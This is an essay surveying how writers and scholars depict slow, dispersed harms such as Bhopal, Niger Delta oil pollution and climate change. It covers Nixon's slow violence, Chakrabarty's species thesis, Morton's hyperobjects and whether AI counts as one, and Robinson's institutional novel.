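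On a December night in 1984, poisonous gas escaped from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, that belonged to the American company Union Carbide. Estimates of the immediate deaths range from 4,000 to 15,000, and by some estimates 100,000 residents are still ill. Indra Sinha set his novel *Animal's People* (2007) about twenty years after the leak, in an invented city called Khaufpur, where the disaster has never really ended. Fire has broken out in the abandoned factory, and each monsoon washes more of its chemicals into the wells. Thirteen judges in turn have failed to get the American owners, whom everyone calls the "Kampani", into court.

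The narrator, a nineteen-year-old called Animal, has walked on all fours since he was six, when the poison twisted his spine. His injury makes the delayed harm visible in every scene, so Sinha doesn't have to keep explaining it. In one scene Animal carries a sick child on his back, and Nixon reads his bent body as an emblem of a whole city burdened by what a foreign company left behind.

Animal's voice matters as much as his body. He talks into a journalist's tape recorder, and he is rude, funny and more worried about his virginity than about justice. Nixon places him in the tradition of the picaresque, a kind of novel that began in sixteenth-century Spain, in which a poor rogue describes living by his wits. An innocent victim who made speeches against the Kampani would soon tire most readers. Animal keeps his distance from the local activists, so his description of the dead factory grounds,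 with no birdsong and no insects, doesn't sound like campaigning. It also closely resembles Carson's fable.

Sinha said he could have set the book in Brazil, West Africa, the Philippines or anywhere else the chemical industry had destroyed people's lives. Khaufpur therefore stands for many places, as Carson's town does, although Sinha did not have to combine disasters from different places because Bhopal had suffered them all.

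Sinha had two advantages that a climate novelist may lack. His story has a beginning that everyone remembers, which the characters call "that night", and Animal's injury is visible. Most of the damage in such a city is in people's lungs and blood, where a passer-by wouldn't see it. An injury striking enough to serve as an emblem is seldom typical, so a reader could come away thinking that poisoning usually looks like Animal's.

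### Testimony from the Niger Delta

Ken Saro-Wiwa was already famous in Nigeria when he took up the cause of the Ogoni, his own people, who number about half a million and live above some of the country's oil. He had written novels and 150 episodes of a television comedy that drew 30 million viewers. In the 1990s he mostly wrote political tracts, speeches and a prison diary instead.

Much of the writing about the delta is testimony. One witness whom Nixon quotes describes an oilfield accident near the village of Dere that covered farms and streams in oil for miles, so that hungry people dived into it to pull up rotten yams. Another describes the flares that oil companies use to burn off unwanted gas, in a way that readers who know nothing about flaring can imagine. The people of Dere used to have twelve hours of day and twelve of night, the witness says, but Shell-BP has given them about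 ten years of continuous daylight.

Saro-Wiwa also had to argue about what to call the harm. Greenpeace told him it did not work in Africa. Amnesty International said it could act only if soldiers were killing people or detaining them without trial. He replied that the Ogoni "were being killed all right, but in an unconventional way". He began to describe pollution as a weapon in an "unconventional war", and to present the Ogoni as one of many small peoples whom governments and companies were destroying, with several "Ogonis" in almost every country. After he combined the language of minority rights with that of the environment, both organisations took up the cause.

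By then, however, some of the violence was sudden. After a rally against Shell in January 1993, the police razed 27 villages. In November 1995 the military government hanged Saro-Wiwa and eight other Ogoni men. He had spent years looking for an image that would make foreigners notice a gradual poisoning, and his sudden death provided one. Ten years later, protesters against a Shell project in the west of Ireland painted a huge mural of him with one of his poems in Irish.

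### A tree and a dam

Soil erosion is even harder to dramatise than an oil spill. The Kenyan activist Wangari Maathai gave it an enemy by comparing the thousands of tons of topsoil that rain and wind carry out of her country to territory lost in an invasion. She wrote that a government would send the army against an invader, but nobody treats the loss of soil with such urgency.

The Green Belt Movement, which Maathai founded, also had a fitting emblem in the sapling, a practical remedy for erosion that grows about as gradually as the soil disappears. The movement paid about 100,000 women to plant some 30 million trees. In the late 1990s President Daniel arap Moi's government began clearing Karura Forest, on the edge of Nairobi, and selling the land cheaply to political allies. When Maathai and her followers arrived with oak saplings, guards attacked them with clubs and whips. Nixon remarks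 that slow violence usually happens "in the passive voice", with nobody clearly responsible, but at Karura anyone could see who was cutting down the trees and who was planting new ones.

The Indian novelist Arundhati Roy's essay "The Greater Common Good" (1999) attacks the plan for some 3,000 dams on the Narmada river and its tributaries. The size of the largest dams helped to hide the harm, because politicians could show them off as proof of progress and engineers could state their exact height. Roy wrote instead about the farming villages that the water would cover, and about the fact that nobody knew how many people the dams would displace. She treats the missing number as evidence of how little the planners cared. She also traces the money to the World Bank and the international dam industry, presenting the valley as an example of a worldwide system.

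Many readers abroad first heard of the valley from Roy, but some Indian critics accused her of being self-serving. Nixon grants that the writer-activists he discusses have moved some distance from the poverty they describe, but he considers them mostly honourable go-betweens. Others have asked whether the people these writers describe need go-betweens.

### Out of sight to whom?

In *Slow violence and toxic geographies*, the geographer Thom Davies (2019) objects to the words "out of sight" in Nixon's definition. Between 2016 and 2018 he did research in Freetown, a mostly Black settlement in Louisiana that former slaves founded in 1872. It lies on an 85-mile stretch of the Mississippi with 136 petrochemical plants and seven oil refineries. A woman he calls Daisy, who had lived there for seven decades, told him that the air was sometimes so full of gas she could hardly breathe, and that the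 grass no longer turned as green as it once did. Her neighbours described dying trees and missing frogs and birds, and showed him cracks that had opened around their doors since the industry arrived.

Davies calls these "slow observations". He argues that residents can make them because the harm is slow, which gives them decades to compare one year with another. The same slow pace hides the pollution from newspaper readers. Davies often couldn't see the changes himself until residents pointed them out.

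Davies mainly concludes that slow violence continues because the victims' stories "do not count", not because nobody has told a gripping enough one. In 2016 lawyers and local representatives argued that a new methanol plant near Freetown would break civil rights law by harming mainly Black residents, but the plant still got its permits. If he is right, a better novel about Freetown would change little unless it also changed whom the regulators listen to.

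This is a fair criticism of Nixon's definition but less so of his book, which discusses at length who has the authority to count as a witness. The Ogoni case partly supports both Davies and Nixon. Amnesty had heard Saro-Wiwa's story and turned it down under its own rules, as Davies would expect. It changed its mind after he reframed the story, as Nixon would expect, but also after the police started shooting, so it is hard to tell how much the writing achieved.

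Davies accepts that residents can't sense radiation or many industrial chemicals either, and that those who fall ill may never prove the cause. This limit matters more for climate change. A farmer in the Bengal delta can taste salt in the water long before a novelist writes about it, but can't connect it to power stations on other continents by taste alone. Scientists have to establish that connection, and writers can help people understand it.

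### Slow violence with a culprit

Most of these cases have an identifiable culprit. Sinha's Kampani is plainly Union Carbide, Saro-Wiwa blamed both Shell and the military government, and Maathai's opponents sent guards. Uneven Earth's *Slow violence* (2021) warns against treating such harm as an "inexplicable force", because that would take the politics out of it.

Delay can even benefit the people responsible. In an interview with Social Text (2011), Nixon said that they can "build forgetfulness into their economic strategy", since they expect never to pay. Dow Chemical took over Union Carbide in 2001, then denied responsibility for what Union Carbide had done. Sinha left this out of his novel, perhaps because readers would have found it too convenient.

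Most of these writers therefore had an opponent to write against, unlike someone writing about a catastrophe that nobody intends. Their success shows that writers can overcome slowness and distance, but it is weaker evidence that they can make visible a harm that nobody directs. Carson comes closest to that problem, because farmers, householders and town councils all did the spraying. Maathai faced it too, since soil erosion has many causes, including drought and the desperation of poor farmers. But her most dramatic confrontation was over a forest that identifiable people were cutting down.

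Nixon wouldn't want climate writers to give up on blame. In the same interview he objected to "species thinking", which blames humanity as a whole for climate change when many nations have contributed very little to it. But the blame for climate change is shared much more widely than the blame for Bhopal, though the two kinds of case can overlap, as they do in the gas flares of the Niger Delta. According to a 1995 World Bank report, oil companies in Nigeria burned off 76 per cent of the natural gas produced with their oil, compared with 0.6 per cent in the United States. In the mid-1990s this flaring released about 35 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. A villager could name the company whose flare kept her children awake, but nobody could say which flood the flare's carbon dioxide had helped to cause once it had mixed with everyone else's.

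## Can anyone experience humanity as a force that changes the planet?

Dipesh Chakrabarty defends a version of the "species thinking" that Nixon rejects. In *The Climate of History*, an essay that Eurozine republished in 2009, he explains why about twenty-five years of reading theories of globalization, Marxist accounts of capitalism and postcolonial criticism had not really prepared him for climate change. The essay is about what historians can understand, but it matters to novelists too, because historians and novelists both try to show what it was like to be somebody else.

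### The four theses

Chakrabarty's first thesis is that climate science has ended the old separation between human history and natural history. The philosopher R. G. Collingwood held that events in nature have no "inside". We can ask what Caesar was thinking when he crossed the Rubicon, but an earthquake has no thoughts to recover. Many historians also assumed that the environment changes too slowly to concern them. Stalin wrote in 1938 that any important change in geography takes millions of years. People are now changing the climate within a few generations, which in Chakrabarty's terms makes them geological agents as well as biological ones. Each of us is a biological agent, who eats, breathes and perhaps has children, but we are geological agents only collectively. We became so recently, once we were numerous enough and had powerful enough machines.

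The second thesis concerns freedom. Since about 1750, philosophers of freedom have mostly asked how people could escape oppression by other people. They didn't notice that people were meanwhile gaining the power to alter the planet, although most modern freedoms require a lot of energy.

The third thesis is that historians need the long history of the human species alongside the much shorter history of capitalism. Farming began about ten thousand years ago, after the ice age ended and temperatures settled into a range that allowed grasses such as wheat and barley to grow. Every economic system since then has depended on that temperature range, which no economic system created.

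The fourth thesis, about the limits of historical understanding, matters most for fiction. In the tradition that Chakrabarty describes, historians understand the past by re-enacting other people's experience in their own minds. E. P. Thompson's history of the English working class, for example, reconstructs what it was like to work for a capitalist employer. But "we humans never experience ourselves as a species", Chakrabarty writes, so there is no experience for a historian to re-enact. We can work out that the species exists and that it is warming the planet. We can also feel warmly towards mankind, but that doesn't tell us what being a species is like, because "one never experiences being a concept". A person feels a heatwave or wades through a flooded street, and has to infer the rest. (Timothy Morton's word for something that we can calculate but never perceive whole is a hyperobject.)

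This clarifies Chakrabarty's contrast between climate change and nuclear war. A nuclear war would have had an inside, the thoughts of the people who chose to start it. Historians can study what Kennedy and Khrushchev feared in October 1962, and if either had launched his missiles, a surviving historian could have asked why. Climate change comes from the actions of billions of people, each with their own thoughts and reasons. They traveled and burned coal for many purposes, but none of them did so in order to warm the planet.

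Even in a nuclear war, humanity would not have acted as one. In *Derangements of Scale* (2012), the critic Timothy Clark recalls the French writer Maurice Blanchot's argument that it is misleading to say humanity could "destroy itself", because humanity is not a single agent. For almost everyone, the bomb would have been as arbitrary as the turtle that supposedly fell from the sky and killed the playwright Aeschylus.

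### One person's share

According to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), the world will emit about 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2026. Suppose that one fairly well-off person, with a car and a liking for foreign holidays, is responsible for ten tonnes, roughly twice the world average. The share is

10 ÷ 38,200,000,000 ≈ 0.00000000026,

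or one part in 3.8 billion. The world as a whole emits ten tonnes in less than a hundredth of a second. If a short drive produces four kilograms, it accounts for about one part in ten trillion of the year's emissions.

Scientists could not detect one person's emissions in the global total. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* (2026) puts all human emissions of carbon dioxide in 2025, including those from clearing land, at 42.8 billion tonnes, give or take 3.2 billion. That margin of error equals the yearly emissions of 320 million people who each emit ten tonnes.

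But a tiny share of a huge harm can still be a serious harm. If a year's fossil emissions eventually did ten trillion dollars of damage (a figure chosen only for the arithmetic), ten tonnes would account for about 2,600 dollars of it. Most people would consider it wrong to do that much damage to a neighbour's house. The damage from emissions is spread in minute amounts across a vast number of people, many of them not yet born.

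A film-maker can show a drive in every detail, down to the fumes from the exhaust, and still not show the harm it does to the climate. This is partly because the warming is delayed, but the harm would be missing from the film even if every emission warmed the air at once. The drive is dangerous because of the number of other drives, and Clark points out that this number is not present in any one of them. In a world with only a thousand cars, the same drive would look identical but do almost no harm.

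One vote, like one drive, hardly ever decides anything. Film-makers still depict elections easily, because officials count the votes and a film can cut from the polling booth to the result that night. Driving is harder to depict this way because no one will ever announce the result of a drive.

### Scale effects and the novel of choices

Clark borrows the term "scale effect" from engineering. A small wooden model of a building may stand while a full-size building made the same way collapses, because some forces matter only at the larger size. Consumption works like this too. As more people drive, the total harm grows even though each driver's share of it shrinks. Habits that were harmless or even admirable when few people could afford them become destructive when billions can.

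Clark thinks people talk strangely about the environment because they jump between the scale of one person and the scale of the planet. Someone who buys a slightly cleaner car is said to be "saving the planet". A poster in many workplaces shows the Earth as a thermostat dial, with the words "You control climate change."

Clark reads Raymond Carver's short story "Elephant" (1988) at three scales to see how scale changes the meaning of fiction. The narrator is a blue-collar worker whose mother, brother, children and former wife all need money from him. He resents it, then forgives them. One morning he sets off to work on foot, and a workmate picks him up and drives at top speed in a car the workmate hasn't paid for. Read as the story of one man and his family over a few years, "Elephant" is about generosity. Most critics read it against a few decades of American history and find a protest about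 what the economy does to people like him. Clark's third reading sets it against the whole planet between 1688 and 2288. At this scale, none of the characters looks poor. The brother had two cars before he sold one, the daughter's household has a car as well as a trailer, and the mother has her own home. The number of separate households the narrator is paying for, and the amount of fuel they all need, become the most noticeable parts of the story.

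Climate change is awkward for a novel built on individual choices, because readers expect a choice to have consequences that they can judge. If a heroine saves the coast by giving up her car, the plot is false. If the sea rises anyway, her sacrifice looks pointless, although it would have been worth making if enough other people had made it. The novelist can have the decision strain her marriage instead, which is a perfectly good plot, but it doesn't show what her choice does to the sea.

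The planetary reading also makes many choices look less free. The brother in "Elephant" promises to drive fifty miles a day to a new job. In a country built around cars he has little alternative, so Clark pays more attention to roads and houses than to what the characters believe. But Clark goes too far when he writes that an average person's decision to fill a kettle will almost certainly have more real consequence than their political opinions. Political opinions sometimes lead to laws, which can regulate every kettle in the country.

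Governments can also change emissions by accident. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports a projected fall of about 0.4 per cent, though the range of estimates includes a small rise. It attributes the fall largely to the war in Iran and the closing of the Strait of Hormuz, which cut the use of oil. Some 15 million people who each emit ten tonnes a year would have had to stop emitting altogether to have the same effect.

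Clark admits that the planetary scale cannot simply overrule the other scales. On that scale, people are things that consume resources, and the worst thing Carver's narrator has done is to have two children. Clark finds this almost too brutal, and concludes that the man is truly generous and also part of a disaster he doesn't understand. Because Carver did not put the six hundred years into "Elephant" himself, Clark's experiment shows what an informed reader can do with a story but is no evidence that a writer can depict that scale.

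### Which humans?

Chakrabarty's critics object that "humanity" is the wrong name for whatever is changing the climate. In the best-known version of this objection, *The geology of mankind?*, Malm and Hornborg (2014) argue that humankind in general did not create the fossil economy and does not keep it going. They say the usual story of the Anthropocene explains our species' power over the Earth by abilities it evolved, above all the control of fire. But people controlled fire for hundreds of thousands of years without building steam-powered factories, so fire alone can't explain why some people eventually built them. To explain that, a historian has to look at the particular owners who invested in steam and the states that helped them. *Who Lit This Fire?* gives the example of the British Empire, which did much to spread the fossil economy by imposing steam power on India and other colonies.

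On this view, inequality is part of the explanation, and a history that begins with "humans" and mentions rich and poor later misdescribes what happened. *Scale Critique for the Anthropocene* reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. Different physical constraints apply at different sizes, so one cannot get from a person to the species by zooming smoothly outwards, as Charles and Ray Eames do in their film *Powers of Ten*.

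Malm and Hornborg also consider the species story an obstacle to action. If burning fuel is simply what humans do, there is nobody to oppose and not much to change, whereas others can take apart a system that particular people built for their own benefit.

Chakrabarty had already answered some of this in his 2009 essay, where he asks why anyone should include the poor, who emit so little, under a word like "mankind". He grants that the rich and mainly Western nations have emitted most, and he denies that anything inherent in the species led to the Anthropocene. People "stumbled into it" through a series of accidents, including the change from wood to coal. The argument about fire is therefore a stronger objection to other writers than to him. He adds that socialist countries burned fossil fuels as readily as capitalist ones, which shows that abolishing private owners would not have been enough.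 But this doesn't make the species responsible, because the Soviet state, like a mill owner, was a particular actor and not humanity as a whole.

Chakrabarty offered another defence in *The Human Condition in the Anthropocene*, his 2015 lectures at Yale. He said that "anthropos", the Greek word for human in "Anthropocene", refers to a cause without assigning blame. It distinguishes this warming from earlier episodes caused by volcanoes, asteroids or moving continents. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is about causes as well as blame. An investigator who finds that people, not lightning, started a forest fire has learned something important but still doesn't know which people started it.

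The sharpest dispute is over Chakrabarty's 2009 claim that in the climate crisis, unlike the crises of capitalism, there are "no lifeboats here for the rich and the privileged". He mentioned fires in wealthy Californian neighbourhoods. Malm and Hornborg criticised the claim, and Jessica Barnes pointed out that wealthy households have insurance, fireproofing and cars to escape in. Chakrabarty (2016), in *Whose Anthropocene?*, replied that his critics on the left were assuming what the rich like to assume, that money will always let them escape. He asked why rich nations would ever act if only the poor would suffer. But he also wrote that the poor suffer more "for now and the immediate future", and that everyone is affected, though not in the same way. This position is much easier to defend than his 2009 claim, and his critics could accept most of it.

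He then imagined that they were right and that only the privileged lived through a mass extinction, and asked whether the species wouldn't still have survived in them. It would, but nobody had denied that the rich are human, and the example doesn't show who caused the extinction.

Malm and Hornborg have the stronger argument about the causes of climate change, at least for the beginnings of the fossil economy, but the present is less clear. According to the European Commission's *GHG emissions of all world countries* (2026), the six largest emitters are China, the United States, India, the European Union, Russia and Indonesia. Together they have 50.1 per cent of the world's population and produce 62 per cent of its greenhouse gas emissions. National totals don't show the gap between rich and poor Indians, but the people who contribute to emissions now far outnumber the owners of steam power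 in Victorian Britain.

The fourth thesis holds either way. A novelist can follow Malm and Hornborg and write about a mill owner who installs a steam engine. This helps because the mill owner has motives, workers and rivals, and a historian or a reader can re-enact his decision. But he experienced the price of coal and the noise of the machine, and, like his weavers, he did not experience himself changing the climate.

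Chakrabarty exaggerates how unusual it is that nobody can experience humanity as a force that changes the planet. He accepts that people can experience capitalism, yet a weaver experienced a wage cut and an empty cupboard, and had to infer capitalism from them much as we infer global warming from a flood. Novelists have written about classes and nations for two centuries, though nobody has ever been a class or a nation. But members of a class can strike together and citizens can go to war together, so they sometimes feel that they are acting as one, whereas the human species has never done anything comparable.

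Several scholars have told Chakrabarty that novels, films and music might let people experience being a species, which he says they do not. He replied that he had meant the claim partly as a provocation and still thought it true, but that he believed deeply in what the arts could do in the crisis. These positions are compatible because a novelist who cannot describe how it feels to be eight billion people can still describe one person working out that they are among them.

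## What is a hyperobject, and is advanced AI one?

Chakrabarty thinks climate change is hard to grasp partly because nobody has the experience of being a species. Timothy Morton, a scholar of Romantic poetry who turned to philosophy, attributes the difficulty to climate change itself, which is too big for anyone to perceive whole. Morton introduced the word "hyperobject" for such things in 2010 and devoted a book, *Hyperobjects*, to them in 2013. Artists took up the word, and the film-maker Adam McKay named his production company after it.

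In the article *Poisoned Ground*, Morton (2013) defines hyperobjects as things spread so widely in time and space that they "can be thought and computed, but not directly touched or seen". The main example is global warming, a change in temperature averaged over the planet's whole surface and several decades. Morton's other examples include nuclear radiation, tectonic plates and evolution.

### The five properties

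The first property is viscosity, which means that hyperobjects stick to people. Nobody can step outside global warming, and people who learn more about it find more ways in which they are involved. Someone who starts by worrying about their car soon has to worry about what they eat and where their pension is invested.

Nonlocality means that a hyperobject isn't in any one place. Morton describes the rain of a particular storm as only a "local manifestation" of global warming, a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Levi Bryant. The word "nonlocality" comes from quantum theory, but the example doesn't depend on quantum physics.

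Morton explains temporal undulation, which the article calls "molten temporality", with the theory of relativity. Massive bodies distort time, so it runs faster on a plane than on the ground. This is true but unrelated to why the climate is hard to picture. The media scholar Martin Zeilinger (2022) gives a more useful explanation in *AI Art as a Hyperobject-Like Portal to Global Warming*. The carbon dioxide in the air comes from living matter that took millions of years to turn into oil, which people are burning now, and the warming will last for centuries.

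Phasing means that hyperobjects seem to come and go, as the seasons do, although they never stop. Morton borrows the term from phase space, an imaginary space in which each point stands for one possible state of a system. People experience the changing climate one state at a time. In the ordinary weeks after a drought or a hurricane, it is easy to think the trouble has passed.

Interobjectivity, the least familiar of the five, means that things are connected, and known, through the marks they leave on one another. A dinosaur treads in mud, the mud becomes rock, and 65 million years later somebody looks at a foot-shaped hole. A shrunken glacier and a bleached reef similarly record global warming, each incompletely. The idea can mislead a writer into seeing marks everywhere. Morton suggests that warming may have helped cause Japan's 2011 earthquake by changing the ocean's temperature and so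 the pressure on the Earth's crust, but gives no evidence.

### Why call it an object?

Morton calls global warming an object, though most people would call it a process. This usage comes from object-oriented ontology, a school of philosophy that Graham Harman founded. Harman started from Martin Heidegger's remark that a carpenter hardly notices a hammer until it breaks, and concluded that part of every thing always stays hidden, from other things as well as from people. An object in this sense is more than the particles it consists of and more than what anyone thinks of it or does with it. González Arribas (2025), in *Ontología oscura*, explains that companies, states and fictional characters therefore count as objects too, and that none of them is more real than the others.

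This lets Morton treat global warming as a real thing and not just a label for many measurements. It also implies that nobody will ever see all of it. But if no object is ever fully accessible, this can't be what makes hyperobjects special. Morton replies that hyperobjects are so large and last so long, compared with people, that they make a strangeness common to all things obvious. It is harder to defend Morton's claim that the rain on your head is "less real" than the global warming behind it, since the school holds that nothing is more real than anything else.

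The useful part of the idea doesn't depend on this philosophy. Scientists can calculate the planet's average temperature, but nobody can feel it.

*Nature is What Hurts*, Seguin's (2016) review of the book, defends the word "object" on practical grounds. He thinks people who call global warming a process hesitate to blame it for any particular drought, whereas an object can plainly do things to other objects. But people often blame processes, as when they say rust brought down a bridge. Climate scientists also estimate how much more likely warming has made a particular heatwave by comparing simulations with and without the extra greenhouse gases, and they can do this without first deciding whether warming is an object or a process.

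### Black holes and plastic bags

The most obvious objection to the concept of hyperobjects is that it covers too many things. *hyposubjects* (Morton and Boyer, 2021), a book of dialogues between Morton and the anthropologist Dominic Boyer, adds black holes, antibiotics, plastic bags, capitalism and the proletariat. It also adds the human species, which makes Chakrabarty's geological agent a hyperobject. Such a mixed category can't explain why climate change is hard to depict, because some of its members are easy to depict. A black hole has a position and an edge, and Christopher Nolan showed one in *Interstellar*, while anyone can film a plastic bag. Morton and Boyer presumably mean all the plastic bags in the world, but then all the teaspoons in the world should also count as a hyperobject.

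Morton and Boyer don't seem to mind, and remark that the idea could apply to anything big and difficult to think about. McKenzie Wark, in Public Seminar's *From OOO to POO* (2015), suggests that a writer's body of work might be a hyperobject. Wark has problems with Morton's ideas as theory but enjoys them as poetry. The word is probably best read that way, as a metaphor, because a definition that covers both black holes and plastic bags is too broad to classify things well.

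Another objection is that calling something a hyperobject presents what people have done as a thing. Seguin points out that hyperobjects such as radiation and global warming are largely the results of human action, although Morton wants to draw attention away from humans. A writer who says that global warming flooded a town can leave out the people who sold and burned the fuel. Malm and Hornborg made much the same complaint about the term "humanity".

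Morton's later work with Boyer partly answers this objection by blaming a certain kind of person, the "hypersubject", who is typically white, male, northern, well fed and used to being in charge. But Morton and Boyer also trace the trouble back some 12,000 years to the beginnings of agriculture, which is too long ago to help anyone decide which people to oppose now.

The most serious objection is that awe replaces politics. Seguin quotes a passage in which Morton considers hybrid cars, solar panels, nuclear power and a revolution, finds fault with each, and concludes that every position is "wrong". Seguin calls this a kind of quietism. Will Davies, in *The uncanniness of climate*, finds it unclear why Morton even minds the destruction, since Morton appeals neither to people's need for a healthy environment nor to a coming apocalypse.

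Morton and Boyer do see the danger that people will find some comfort in feeling helpless. They say that if you imagine yourself as a sucker on a tentacle of Cthulhu, the gigantic monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, you needn't bother with dull jobs like putting solar panels on the roof. They propose "subscendence" in response, the idea that a whole is less than the sum of its parts. An electricity grid is one thing with countless parts, each of which is also something besides a part of the grid. A small German town can therefore switch off its section and do something else with it. By the same reasoning, they say, neoliberalism is physically huge but "ontologically" smaller than a single polar bear.

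This is more encouraging than the passage about hybrid cars, but the number of parts in a thing is a poor guide to its power. An army can shell a town even though its thousands of soldiers are also fathers and amateur footballers. Morton and Boyer's example also works better for grids than for the climate, because a town that leaves the grid is still exposed to climate change.

Morton advises artists to make work that resembles a hyperobject in its form instead of work that is merely about one. One example is a piece by the composer JLiat, a recording of the Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954. Morton listened to it once on headphones and was too frightened to play it again. The recording may convey enormous force, but a bomb test is deliberate and the explosion is over quickly, so it can't convey slowness or a lack of intention.

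### Which AI?

Morton's remarks on AI in *hyposubjects* grew out of conversations in 2014, years before today's chatbots. Morton and Boyer mock the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with superior machines, and suspect that men's fear of cleverer machines is really a fear of powerful women. They also point out that people already live among things cleverer than themselves, such as the biosphere. They do call the all-powerful AI of films a hyperobject, such as Skynet in *The Terminator* or the machines of *The Matrix*. Its opposite, for them, is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into the furniture.

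"AI" can mean a single model, a single conversation with that model, or the whole system of companies, chips, data and users.

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Nobody can understand it by reading the numbers, and each reply shows only a small part of what it could produce, which is a little like phasing. But the file is stored on particular machines, and its owner can copy, move or delete it. If the owner publishes the weights, thousands of people may keep copies, and nobody can be sure of deleting them all. Even so, each copy is complete, whereas no flood contains all of global warming. A model is very complicated, but it isn't spread out in the way Morton's definition requires.

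A conversation is even further from being a hyperobject, and relates to the wider AI system roughly as a shower of rain relates to the climate. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) describes a conversation with Anthropic's model Claude about Kant's view of time, held on 9 and 10 February 2025. It had a beginning and an end, and a person could read all of it in one sitting.

That wider system is the only serious candidate for a hyperobject, and recent scholars of AI often start from it. Lungu (2025), in *Large Language Models as Revolutionary Media Objects*, treats language models as part of an emerging infrastructure of digital capitalism. *Synthetic media and computational capitalism* (2025) argues that no one can understand AI from its technical design, its products or its economics alone. As an indication of the system's size, UCHRI's *Rocks, Water, Words*, an essay on the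 materials that AI depends on, put the AI spending of just five American companies at more than $560 billion for 2024 and 2025 combined.

### Testing the whole system

Zeilinger goes through Morton's five properties and concludes that AI behaves "somewhat like" a hyperobject. He has a good case on viscosity. AI is used to select what people see on social media, recommend what they buy and monitor them in the street. Someone who has never opened a chatbot may still have written some of the text that companies train their models on. However, Zeilinger limits this claim to the networked parts of the world. Climate change reaches further, because the sea also rises at a fishing village that has no internet and little to do with AI.

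Nonlocality fits AI less well. No single building contains the whole system, but its data centres and chip factories have addresses and owners, so a government that wanted to restrict AI would know where to send inspectors. Zeilinger also mentions quantum computing, but this doesn't support the comparison, because today's AI systems run on ordinary chips.

The system does seem to phase in and out of view. A woman may think about AI on the day a bank's software turns down her loan, then forget about it for a month while other software sets the prices she pays. But companies are responsible for some of this invisibility. Although no law could let her see the climate, one could require the bank to tell her what made the decision.

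Zeilinger sees AI as interobjective because it connects chips, sensors, cables and people. This is true, but the postal service also connects vans, sorting machines, letter boxes and people, so interobjectivity does little to distinguish AI.

AI does not meet the criterion of temporal undulation. Zeilinger points out that AI systems can calculate events in the remote past and future, but an almanac can predict an eclipse centuries ahead without being a long-lasting object. *Synthetic media and computational capitalism* describes how an image generator working "in the style of" a past period reduces that period to a set of visual features detached from their moment in history. This flattens time, whereas Morton's hyperobjects stretch it. Zeilinger concedes that AI doesn't match Morton's description of hyperobjects as the "longest-lasting objects" people know, because it depends on electricity,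 hardware and human operators. If the power went off everywhere, AI would stop the same day, but the carbon dioxide already in the air would keep the planet warm for centuries.

So the whole system has four of the five properties, some of them only loosely, and is a hyperobject in roughly the sense that capitalism is. Even this conclusion depends on how broadly one defines AI, as Zeilinger acknowledges. He counts any combination of technologies, operations and effects that people can see as resulting from intelligent behaviour, a definition so broad that it might include a cathedral.

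Zeilinger wants such a broad definition because his real subject is a work of art about the climate. In *Asunder* (2019), by Tega Brain, Julian Oliver and Bengt Sjölén, an AI "environmental manager" analyses data about the Earth and proposes ways to keep it habitable, such as levelling mountain ranges or replacing whole cities with forest. Screens show what the altered land would look like from the air. Zeilinger thinks these impossible plans help visitors grasp how much would have to change. He admits that the plans are tempting to dismiss as nonsense, and he reports no evidence of what visitors thought.

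*Challenging the Cosmocracy of Certainty* (Braun and Zanotti, 2026) goes further than Zeilinger. It rejects the idea of AI as a "thing" and calls AI a paradoxical hyperobject, which can be both poison and cure "with no spatial or temporal limits". This differs from Morton's idea of hyperobjects as "very large finitudes", which are enormous but not endless. The difference matters because Braun and Zanotti also doubt that prescriptive regulation can tame AI's paradoxical effects. A regulator can count the data centres in a country and find out who owns them, but it would be hard to know where to begin regulating something with no limits.

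### An object that answers

Unlike global warming, an AI model can give a fluent answer when someone asks what it is doing. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) observes that people deal with Claude as an individual and also treat AI in general as a figure of myth. Claude can comment on the myth too, and in one reply it described the robots and superintelligences of science fiction as prophecies that have helped to bring themselves about.

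Such answers are easy to overinterpret. In the conversation about Kant, the user asked Claude to play an AI that evokes its own experience of time for a human, and told it not to restrain its poetic powers. Claude replied that it lived in "a realm of discrete forevers". This shows how well a model can play a part, but it isn't evidence that the model experiences time. It is even less a report from the whole system, because the model producing the reply has no access to its maker's contracts, the chip factories or the millions of other conversations happening at the same time.

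Novelists can make a talking model a character who explains itself, makes promises and lies, which they cannot do with sea-level rise. But that character is only one model, and a reader absorbed in its motives may overlook the companies that run it and the people who have come to depend on it.

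## How have novelists replaced the single hero with institutions, groups and long spans of time?

Nobody can see all of climate change from one place or in one lifetime, so a novelist who follows a single character has to leave most of it out. Some novelists have therefore followed an organisation, a large cast, or the human species over an immense period. In Amy Brady's interview *A Crucial Collapse in "The Ministry for the Future"* (2020), the science fiction writer Kim Stanley Robinson said he wanted to tell a global story lasting several decades, and that the usual structure of a novel, which he loves, didn't really suit it.

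### A ministry as the main character

The Ministry in Robinson's *The Ministry for the Future* (2020) is a United Nations agency in Zurich that represents people not yet born and other living things. Robinson describes its founding in a chapter with no named characters, written almost entirely in the language of treaties. Article 14 of the Paris Agreement requires countries to add up their emissions periodically. The first total is far too high, and delegates point out that Articles 16 and 18 allow them to set up a permanent body to help.

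Shields (2025), in *From Climate Model to Climate Fiction*, sorts the 106 chapters of Robinson's novel into five kinds. Some follow individuals, some follow groups, often in the voice of a "we", and others are summaries of world history, short essays, or riddles in which the sun, a carbon atom or the market describes itself. Shields thinks Robinson needs this mixture because each scale has a weakness. A summary of world events is too abstract to imagine, one person can't see the larger conditions that shape their life, and a local group sees only part of the problem. Thomas (2020), in *The Anthropocene Earth System and Three Human Stories*, similarly thinks histories of the Anthropocene should include both a single global story and many small ones.

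Robinson's favourite discovery was the eyewitness account. In *Response*, a reply to a group of critics, Robinson (2021) says he read collections such as Walter Kempowski's *Swansong 1945*, about the end of the Second World War. Eyewitnesses tend to summarise what happened instead of dramatising it scene by scene, and they often speak many years later, when they know the event mattered. A witness also needs only a few pages and no plot, so Robinson could include miners, refugees and glaciologists without following any of them for long.

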